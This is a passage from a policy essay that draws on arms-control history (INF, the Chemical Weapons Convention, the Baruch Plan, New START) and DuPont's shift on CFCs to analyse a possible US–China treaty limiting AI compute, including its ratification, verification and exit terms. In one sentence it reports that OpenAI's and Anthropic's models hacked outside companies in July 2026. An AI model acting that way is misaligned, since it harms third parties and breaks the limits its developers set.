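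The INF Treaty was an unusually good deal for the United States, since the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, so a president who was not a hawk might also have won 93 votes for it. Edward Rowny, a general who had resigned from the SALT II delegation in protest, backed the treaty. In a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, he recalls that his support surprised people, who thought of him as an "inflexible hawk". The terms may have won him over as much as the president did. Goldfien's other case, the peace between Egypt and Israel, also succeeded, so the two cases can show how such a pairing works but not how often it fails.

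### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Bill Clinton lacked Reagan's reputation and his friendly majority in the Senate. Clinton, a Democrat, submitted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, to a Senate that Republicans controlled by 1995. The negotiations had taken place largely under Reagan and Bush, and the United States signed in January 1993, a week before Bush left office. Clinton still had to make concessions to win Republican votes.

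Helms now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. In 1996 the committee had recommended approving the convention with seven conditions, although Helms was opposed (*Senate Executive Report 104-33*). The administration called off a floor vote that September after Dole, who was running against Clinton for president, came out against the convention. It tried again in 1997, facing a deadline of 29 April, when the convention would take effect with or without the United States. A state outside the convention would have no say in setting up the inspections.

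Several former Republican defence secretaries opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, collected their objections. James Schlesinger called it a "feel-good treaty". Dick Cheney wrote that it was likely to be "ineffective, unverifiable, and unenforceable". Their main complaint was that the worst governments would stay out or cheat, while law-abiding countries opened their factories to inspectors. The day before the vote, Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) said that opinion seemed to have turned against the treaty.

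Clinton's officials had spent months recruiting prominent Republicans to back the treaty, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate Approves Treaty To Ban Chemical War*. Dole changed his mind and endorsed it on 23 April. The administration also negotiated 28 conditions with the Senate. Clinton (1997), in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, said they covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Some strengthened defences against chemical attack, a typical concession to win ratification. Others protected Americans from the inspectors. No chemical sample could leave the country for analysis, for example, and inspectors would need a warrant if an owner refused to let them in.

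In April, Clinton gave Helms a concession unrelated to chemical weapons by agreeing to fold the arms control agency and the information agency into the State Department. Helms had long wanted to abolish several foreign policy agencies. He let the treaty reach the floor and then voted against it. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents to avoid such unrelated favours, because they make an endorsement look like part of a deal. But Clinton needed Helms only to let the other senators vote on the treaty.

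Opponents wanted five further conditions. One would have kept the United States out until Russia had ratified, and another until several hostile states had joined. The Senate struck out all five. On the last day Clinton wrote to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, promising he would be prepared to withdraw if the treaty harmed American security or helped chemical weapons spread. Lott announced his support, and on 24 April the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. It would have failed if eight more Republicans had opposed it. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997).

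The Senate's conditions had grown from seven to 28 in a year. Many did no harm, but those on samples and warrants made it harder to inspect the United States, and other members could claim the same exemptions. If the Senate treated a compute limit the same way, it might forbid data centre logs from leaving the country. China could then do the same, and each side's inspectors would have less information.

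### Why chemical companies wanted inspectors

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, medicines and pesticides, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into ordinary private factories. Companies had plenty of reasons to resist, but a senator pointed out in the Congressional Record that the industry's three main trade associations had repeatedly asked the Senate to approve the convention. Another speaker in the Record cited a letter about the convention, signed by the chief executives of 53 chemical companies, to argue against a rival bill.

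The first senator said the industry had been "intimately involved" in developing the convention. Company experts advised the negotiators in Geneva and opened plants for trial inspections. The resulting rules allow "managed access", under which a factory can cover equipment or switch off computers to protect trade secrets if it satisfies the inspectors another way. Executives who had helped write the rules could tell senators from experience that companies could tolerate them.

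American chemical companies also could lose exports if the Senate rejected the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The industry estimated the loss at up to $600 million a year. Approval would require the companies only to file paperwork and accept inspections, since none of them relied on selling nerve gas.

### DuPont changes sides

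Companies are harder to win over when a treaty would ban their own product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the science but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

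The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont worked on substitutes for a few years, then largely dropped the research in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to regulate further. In September 1986, DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

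As late as early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify a complete ban on CFCs. Within three weeks, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a chance to profit. CFCs were cheap, and many firms could make them. Substitutes would sell for much more, and DuPont was better placed than most competitors to develop them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, put more weight on regulation. American producers feared that Congress or the courts would restrict them at home, as in 1978, while European firms continued as before. A treaty would at least bind their European competitors too.

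The abandoned research suggests that both accounts are partly right. Nobody would pay several times as much for a substitute while the original was legal, so substitutes could not be profitable without regulation. But neither account explains the timing of the final decision as well as the new evidence does. It also helped that CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so giving them up did not threaten the company.

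### What AI companies say they want

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter urging Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 had signed by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress. The letter did not specify how pacing would work. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable mechanism "as soon as possible". After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside companies that month, both firms paused training on new models, but neither adopted a formal pause, and both largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

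In November Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan is for American legislation and would not cap anyone's compute.

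Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape rules for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. The charge has some merit, because a large company can spread the cost of audits over billions of dollars in revenue, which a new company can't do. But the waiting period would mainly hurt the leading companies, since they have much stronger models to hold back. It would be a strange thing for Amodei to include if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's position. Senators could test whether large developers are sincere about any such proposal by exempting small developers and seeing whether the large ones still supported it.

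Amodei's position also shows why the labels "hawk" and "dove" fit AI awkwardly. Anthropic, which he runs, takes a hawkish position on China by supporting strict chip controls. But he wants AI development to slow down for reasons that would apply even if China did not exist. In the ratification model, a dove's endorsement is uninformative because the dove has such independent reasons to want a deal. A senator who hears that Amodei thinks a deal with China is safe may wonder whether he would have wanted to slow down anyway.

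Chip and cloud companies have more to lose. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. A company that has promised to pay for a data centre until the 2050s needs customers for it even if a treaty limits computing power.

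Companies would resist some limits more than others. A ceiling on training runs would still let cloud companies rent out their chips to run existing models, so they might accept it as chemical firms accepted inspection. Laboratories would find the ceiling much harder to accept, because it would stop them from building the product their investors are paying for. A cap on the number of chips would hit Nvidia hardest. Data centres provided about 88 percent of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, whereas CFCs provided 2 percent of DuPont's. Nvidia also has no substitute to sell, though new chips with secure monitoring built in might become one if a treaty required owners to replace their old chips.

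Companies have already shown that they can change US policy on China. In 2026 the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese AI models that anyone can download. American technology firms, many of which build products on those models, objected, and the Center for American Progress reports that the administration has not acted.

DuPont came to support international limits when it expected regulation at home and wanted rules that also bound its foreign competitors. AI companies may be approaching that point. They already face state laws, investigations and an unofficial federal licensing system, which exempts Chinese models that anyone can download. Executives who expect strict American rules have a reason to want a treaty that extends them to China, but those who expect Sacks to win have little reason to want the rules or the treaty.

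### Who could play the hawk in Washington

Trump is the most obvious candidate. He has called AI a race that America must win, and his government has just tightened the chip rules, so few people would suspect him of wanting a limit for its own sake. He could also bring along Republican senators who would vote against the same text from a Democrat. In 2018, Mattes and Weeks suggested that he had a hawk's advantage in talks with North Korea, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical. The advantage also helps only if the hawk wants an agreement. In the model, a president who is hawkish enough never signs one, because even the smallest cut the rival would accept is larger than the president would make.

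A Democratic president would need an endorser, ideally a Republican who knows the classified evidence and has a record of toughness on China. Josh Hawley of Missouri partly fits that description. In 2025 he proposed cutting American AI research off from China, and he joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing mandatory federal testing of advanced AI. Neither bill involved an agreement with Beijing. The military might be even more persuasive. The Joint Chiefs demanded concessions in return for their support in 1963, 1972 and 1979, but senators of both parties took that support seriously.

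Limits may have more potential endorsers than it appears. Cerny and Truex interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 for *Under Pressure* (2024). They found a wide range of views on China, along with complaints of "hawkflation", a pressure to sound tougher than one is. Roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. If that is typical, one respected hawk who spoke up for a limit could make it safer for others to do the same. Public opinion has also shifted. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that most Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, although Republicans still focused on limiting its rise.

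A president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs by making an executive agreement, as Nixon did for the part of SALT I that froze missile launchers. That agreement needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress, and both approved it almost unanimously. The president would have to win over fewer senators, but the next president could drop the agreement more easily than a treaty. Beijing would have to decide whether such a promise was worth shutting down its own projects.

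### Agreement inside the Chinese leadership

Much less is known about who would have to agree in China. The legislature formally ratifies treaties, but it follows the Communist Party's lead, so Xi Jinping and the small group around him would make the real decision. They do not publish their arguments, and officials' speeches show what the Party has decided but seldom who opposed it.

Goldfien's theory implies that Xi's wishes matter more than his reputation. A dovish autocrat can push aside officials who object, as Gorbachev did when he replaced his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Xi has removed many senior generals since 2023, so he could probably overrule military opposition to a limit. It is less clear whether he would want to. In April 2025 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, where he called for self-reliance in chips and software and for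 systems to warn of AI risks. At the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, he said that people must "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Xi's sentence could support several policies. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways. An official who wants the Party to control what chatbots say can support the sentence as readily as one who fears a rogue superintelligence.

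Chinese companies have less power to block a deal than American ones. In 2026 they wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing discouraged them from buying. But a company the Party treats as a national champion may not need to lobby, because its success is already state policy. The security services and the army would probably be harder to satisfy, since they would have to let American inspectors into buildings they now guard. At the Politburo in 1986, Soviet generals objected to letting inspectors in, and outsiders learned how the argument had gone only later, from people who were present.

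## Agreements that were refused, broken or left to expire

Nearly all the arms-control cases covered so far ended in a treaty that both rivals accepted. Frightened leaders, hawkish presidents and offers to give up something valuable preceded those treaties, but they also preceded talks that failed and treaties that did not last. The successful cases alone therefore cannot show that these factors bring agreements about.

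### How rare agreements are

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms-control agreements worldwide since 1713, the date of the earliest one she could identify. That is about seven a decade, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany, and agreements between countries on fairly good terms, so voluntary limits between rivals of similar strength must be rarer.

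Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because of what inspections reveal. They found that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. Three arms races they studied (Iraq's, the great powers' between the world wars, and the superpowers' in the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Arming is expensive, so governments had plenty to gain from the agreements they did not make.

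Neither work gives a success rate, because the 225 agreements could have come from 300 attempts or 3,000. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* partly addresses this by covering agreements proposed since 1945, including ones that never took effect. But it can't include ideas that officials dropped in private because they expected the rival to refuse.

### How studying only successes misleads

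Suppose rivals try to negotiate limits 50 times, 40 times after a frightening event and 10 times without one. Eight of the 40 attempts succeed, as do two of the other 10. The success rate is 20 percent in both cases, so in this example the scares made no difference. A historian who looked only at the ten successes would see that 80 percent followed a scare, and might wrongly conclude that fear produces agreements.

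Successful agreements can show that a condition isn't necessary. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a test ban without foreign inspectors, so rivals can sometimes do without them. To find out whether a condition is enough to produce an agreement, we also have to look at failures.

A good way to study why an agreement failed is to compare it with a similar one that succeeded. Coe and Vaynman compare the failed missile freeze of 1964 with SALT I in 1972, and attribute the different outcomes to spy satellites. In an appendix footnote, they also mention that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States. By 1972 it had caught up. Because both satellite surveillance and the missile balance had changed, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

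### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mining onward, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

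Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, then agree on how to check compliance. The veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

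The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse. It would have had to stop its secret bomb programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs and knew how to build more. It would also have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan in 1946, when fear of the bomb was about as fresh as it could be, so fear alone was not enough to produce an agreement. Unequal terms don't fully explain the refusal, because Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 and China later joined the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Japan kept a fleet that could defend its home waters and China kept its warheads, whereas the Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had a single bomb. Inspection was another obstacle. Negotiators got around it in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the test ban,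 but they could not have done the same in 1946, because nobody could check a ban on all atomic bombs from outside the country.

The order of the steps would matter for AI too. If a proposal froze Chinese training first and delayed American concessions until inspectors were satisfied, China could reasonably compare it to the Baruch Plan. The MIRI draft avoids this by binding both countries at once, although it would leave the United States with more chips.

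### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992.

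The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and spies could not reliably detect violations because, from outside, a laboratory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Washington naval treaty and SALT I had no inspectors either, but they limited battleships and missile silos, which outsiders could see.

The Biological Weapons Convention's 189 members may leave on three months' notice, but none ever has, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Moscow had no need to leave because it could cheat at little risk. A large membership and a lack of withdrawals are therefore poor evidence that governments obey a treaty.

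Even proof of cheating on this scale did not make governments accept inspectors. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman quote.

A limit on AI chips would be easier to check than the convention, because large data centres are hard to hide. But the MIRI draft's restrictions on algorithm research would be about as hard to check as the convention.

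### Two treaties lost in the Senate

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Coe and Vaynman note that much of the Senate debate was about whether the United States would detect Soviet cheating. Because of that year's revolution in Iran, the United States had lost listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests. In January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

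Doubts about verification and Soviet invasions had not always prevented agreement. The Senate had approved the SALT I treaty although the United States relied mainly on satellites to check it, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 only delayed the missile talks. But Carter, unlike Nixon, was a dove, and he still needed hawkish votes when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Although the Senate never approved SALT II, both governments largely kept to its limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

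The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. The treaty needed 67 votes and received 48, with 51 against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that American warheads might become unreliable without testing.

The Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention two and a half years before this defeat, under similar conditions. Both times, Bill Clinton was president, Republicans controlled the Senate, Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and opponents called the treaty unverifiable. In 1997 Clinton's officials had spent months bargaining for Republican votes. In 1999 Helms kept the test ban in his committee until Democrats demanded a vote, and Republican leaders then scheduled one less than two weeks away, which left Clinton no time to make the same kind of deal. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking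 for a delay, but a few opponents insisted on voting. Only four Republicans supported the treaty.

In the cases covered here, every major arms treaty that passed the Senate had prominent hawks behind it, either the president or people the president had won over. Such support therefore looks close to necessary for a compute treaty. It isn't sufficient, because the Joint Chiefs backed SALT II and the Senate never ratified it. The Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 also suggests that a president should keep a treaty off the floor until it has the votes, though opponents may be able to force the timing.

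### When one side wants to leave

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to prevent a race in missile defences. It had no end date and lasted 30 years. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile smaller states. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was too poor to start a new race, so the treaty had lost most of its value to Washington.

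The treaty had survived a serious violation. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The INF Treaty did not survive a similar dispute. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, but American intelligence had found the missile without them. Five years of complaints and sanctions did not persuade Russia to give up the missile. Donald Trump also objected that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

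Washington detected the violation in both disputes, so better sensors would not have changed the outcomes. They differed mainly because Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West enough to tear down the radar, while Vladimir Putin did not want them enough to scrap the missile. A compute agreement could also fail if a state caught cheating no longer valued the deal, or if a third country outside it caught up.

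The hawkish National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate limits that become inconvenient. Soviet biological weapons and the Russian missile support this. But the United States also left the ABM Treaty when its limits became inconvenient. It gave notice and broke no rule, which is more honest than cheating, but the limits still ended.

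### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It was due to run for ten years from 2011 and, as CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* explains, allowed only one five-year extension, which Joe Biden and Putin used in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Russia was trying to discourage American aid to Ukraine. It also refused to discuss a successor treaty, but kept to the limits on its forces.

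In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the New START treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", then told an interviewer in January, "If it expires, it expires," according to a fact sheet by the nuclear security group NTI. He wanted a better agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in decades no treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

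*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ quoted a source who said that the two governments were having no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new offers (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

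Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Trump wants China in the next arms-control treaty, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

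New START expired in 2026 without a replacement, partly because Washington preferred to hold out for a three-way deal that China had already rejected. The earlier START treaty had also expired with no replacement ready, in December 2009, but both governments wanted one and signed New START four months later. Because New START had an end date, it could lapse without either side breaking it or announcing a withdrawal.

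Both countries can now expand their nuclear forces quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that each planned its new weapons assuming the other would keep to the limits, and that both have missiles with room for more warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could "sprint ahead" in a race to add warheads.

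The present deadlock, over nuclear weapons or AI, could end sooner than it seems. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to read, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and may risk a deal with intrusive monitoring. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers thought Reagan was in a "serious position" after a scandal and a midterm defeat, and the INF Treaty followed within a year. Trump suffered a midterm defeat too, when his party lost Congress in November 2026. But Carter was also politically weak when he signed SALT II, and that made the treaty harder to ratify.

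### How long an AI limit should last

Governments have tried several kinds of exit terms.

| Treaty | Agreed duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union cheated |
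| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Three months | It expired in 2026 |
| MIRI draft | Possibly decades | Twelve months | No government has adopted it |

None of the arms and environmental treaties that Lennart Finke surveys in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* includes conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover members that want to leave early. This gap matters less for nuclear weapons, since nobody expects them to become safe. But most supporters of an AI limit want to lift it one day, so they need to state the conditions for lifting it.

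Finke compares several possible conditions for raising a ceiling on training runs. His most important test is how accurately a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. He also asks whether it preserves each state's freedom to decide, whether everyone can tell that it has been met, and whether earlier treaties included a similar condition.

| When the ceiling would rise | Accuracy | Main weakness |
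|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Low | The date arrives whether or not AI is safe |
| Only if all parties consent | Medium | The limit may outlast the danger |
| After a period without AI accidents | Medium | Existing models may be safe when stronger ones would not be |
| Once a joint global AI project exists | Medium | A state whose membership is required can block it |
| Once safety research has advanced enough | High | Governments may disagree about what is enough |

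An accurate condition for lifting the limit is hard to write today. Experts might, for example, require that researchers be able to explain a model's outputs completely, but there is no agreed way to measure that. A company that wanted the limit lifted would also work to pass the test, which would not necessarily make its models safer.

Finke therefore recommends putting the limit in place first and settling the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years. A new organisation, created at the start, would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what to restrict. Unlike that convention, the AI agreement would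 restrict its members from the first day.

A state could leave early after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly built one, he wants members to have time to stay ahead. If no outside country could do this, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

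That would probably lose votes in the Senate. In 1997, Clinton won the last Republican votes he needed for the chemical weapons treaty by promising that he would be prepared to withdraw from it. Senators who distrust China would want at least as much reassurance about AI.

The plan is weakest if the parties disagree in year five. A government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the limit expire, much as Washington let New START lapse. Negotiators could instead make the limit continue automatically unless a party gave notice. A government that wanted to leave would then have to say so publicly, but governments would also be more reluctant to sign the treaty.

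### Preparing for the restart

Critics of a temporary limit expect companies and armies to use the time to prepare for its end. Finke concedes this, noting that developers who are confident that governments will not renew the agreement can prepare to expand. They can also time their lobbying to the end date.

Governments have prepared to exceed arms limits while still observing them. The Soviet Union must have prepared in advance for the burst of nuclear tests that ended the testing moratorium in 1961. Kennedy's generals supported the 1963 test ban treaty only on condition that the United States stay ready to resume testing. Japan started designing the largest battleships ever built while it was still bound by the Washington Naval Treaty, which it had given notice to leave.

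A limit that covers only training runs would leave countries a lot of room to prepare for its expiry. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and a country owns 10 million H100s when the limit expires. On the assumptions used earlier, it could finish a run of 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the old ceiling, in about 12 days. Better algorithms would add to the jump. If they improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run at the ceiling after five years would be equivalent to a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

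Finke would raise the ceiling in steps. If it rose tenfold each year, reaching 10^28 would take four years instead of 12 days, and governments could stop raising it if something went wrong. But the steps would work only if an agreement still bound the parties after the five years ran out.

A short term still has advantages. A leader who would never accept limits on AI for decades might accept them for five years, and inspectors would use that time to show that they can verify compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. However, they had less reason to prepare for its end, because most of them had no bomb programme to restart. The United States and China would both have AI companies ready to expand their training runs when the limits expired. To stop them from stockpiling chips before then, negotiators would have to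 cap the number of chips as well as the size of training runs, and chipmakers would oppose a cap on chips more than any other limit.
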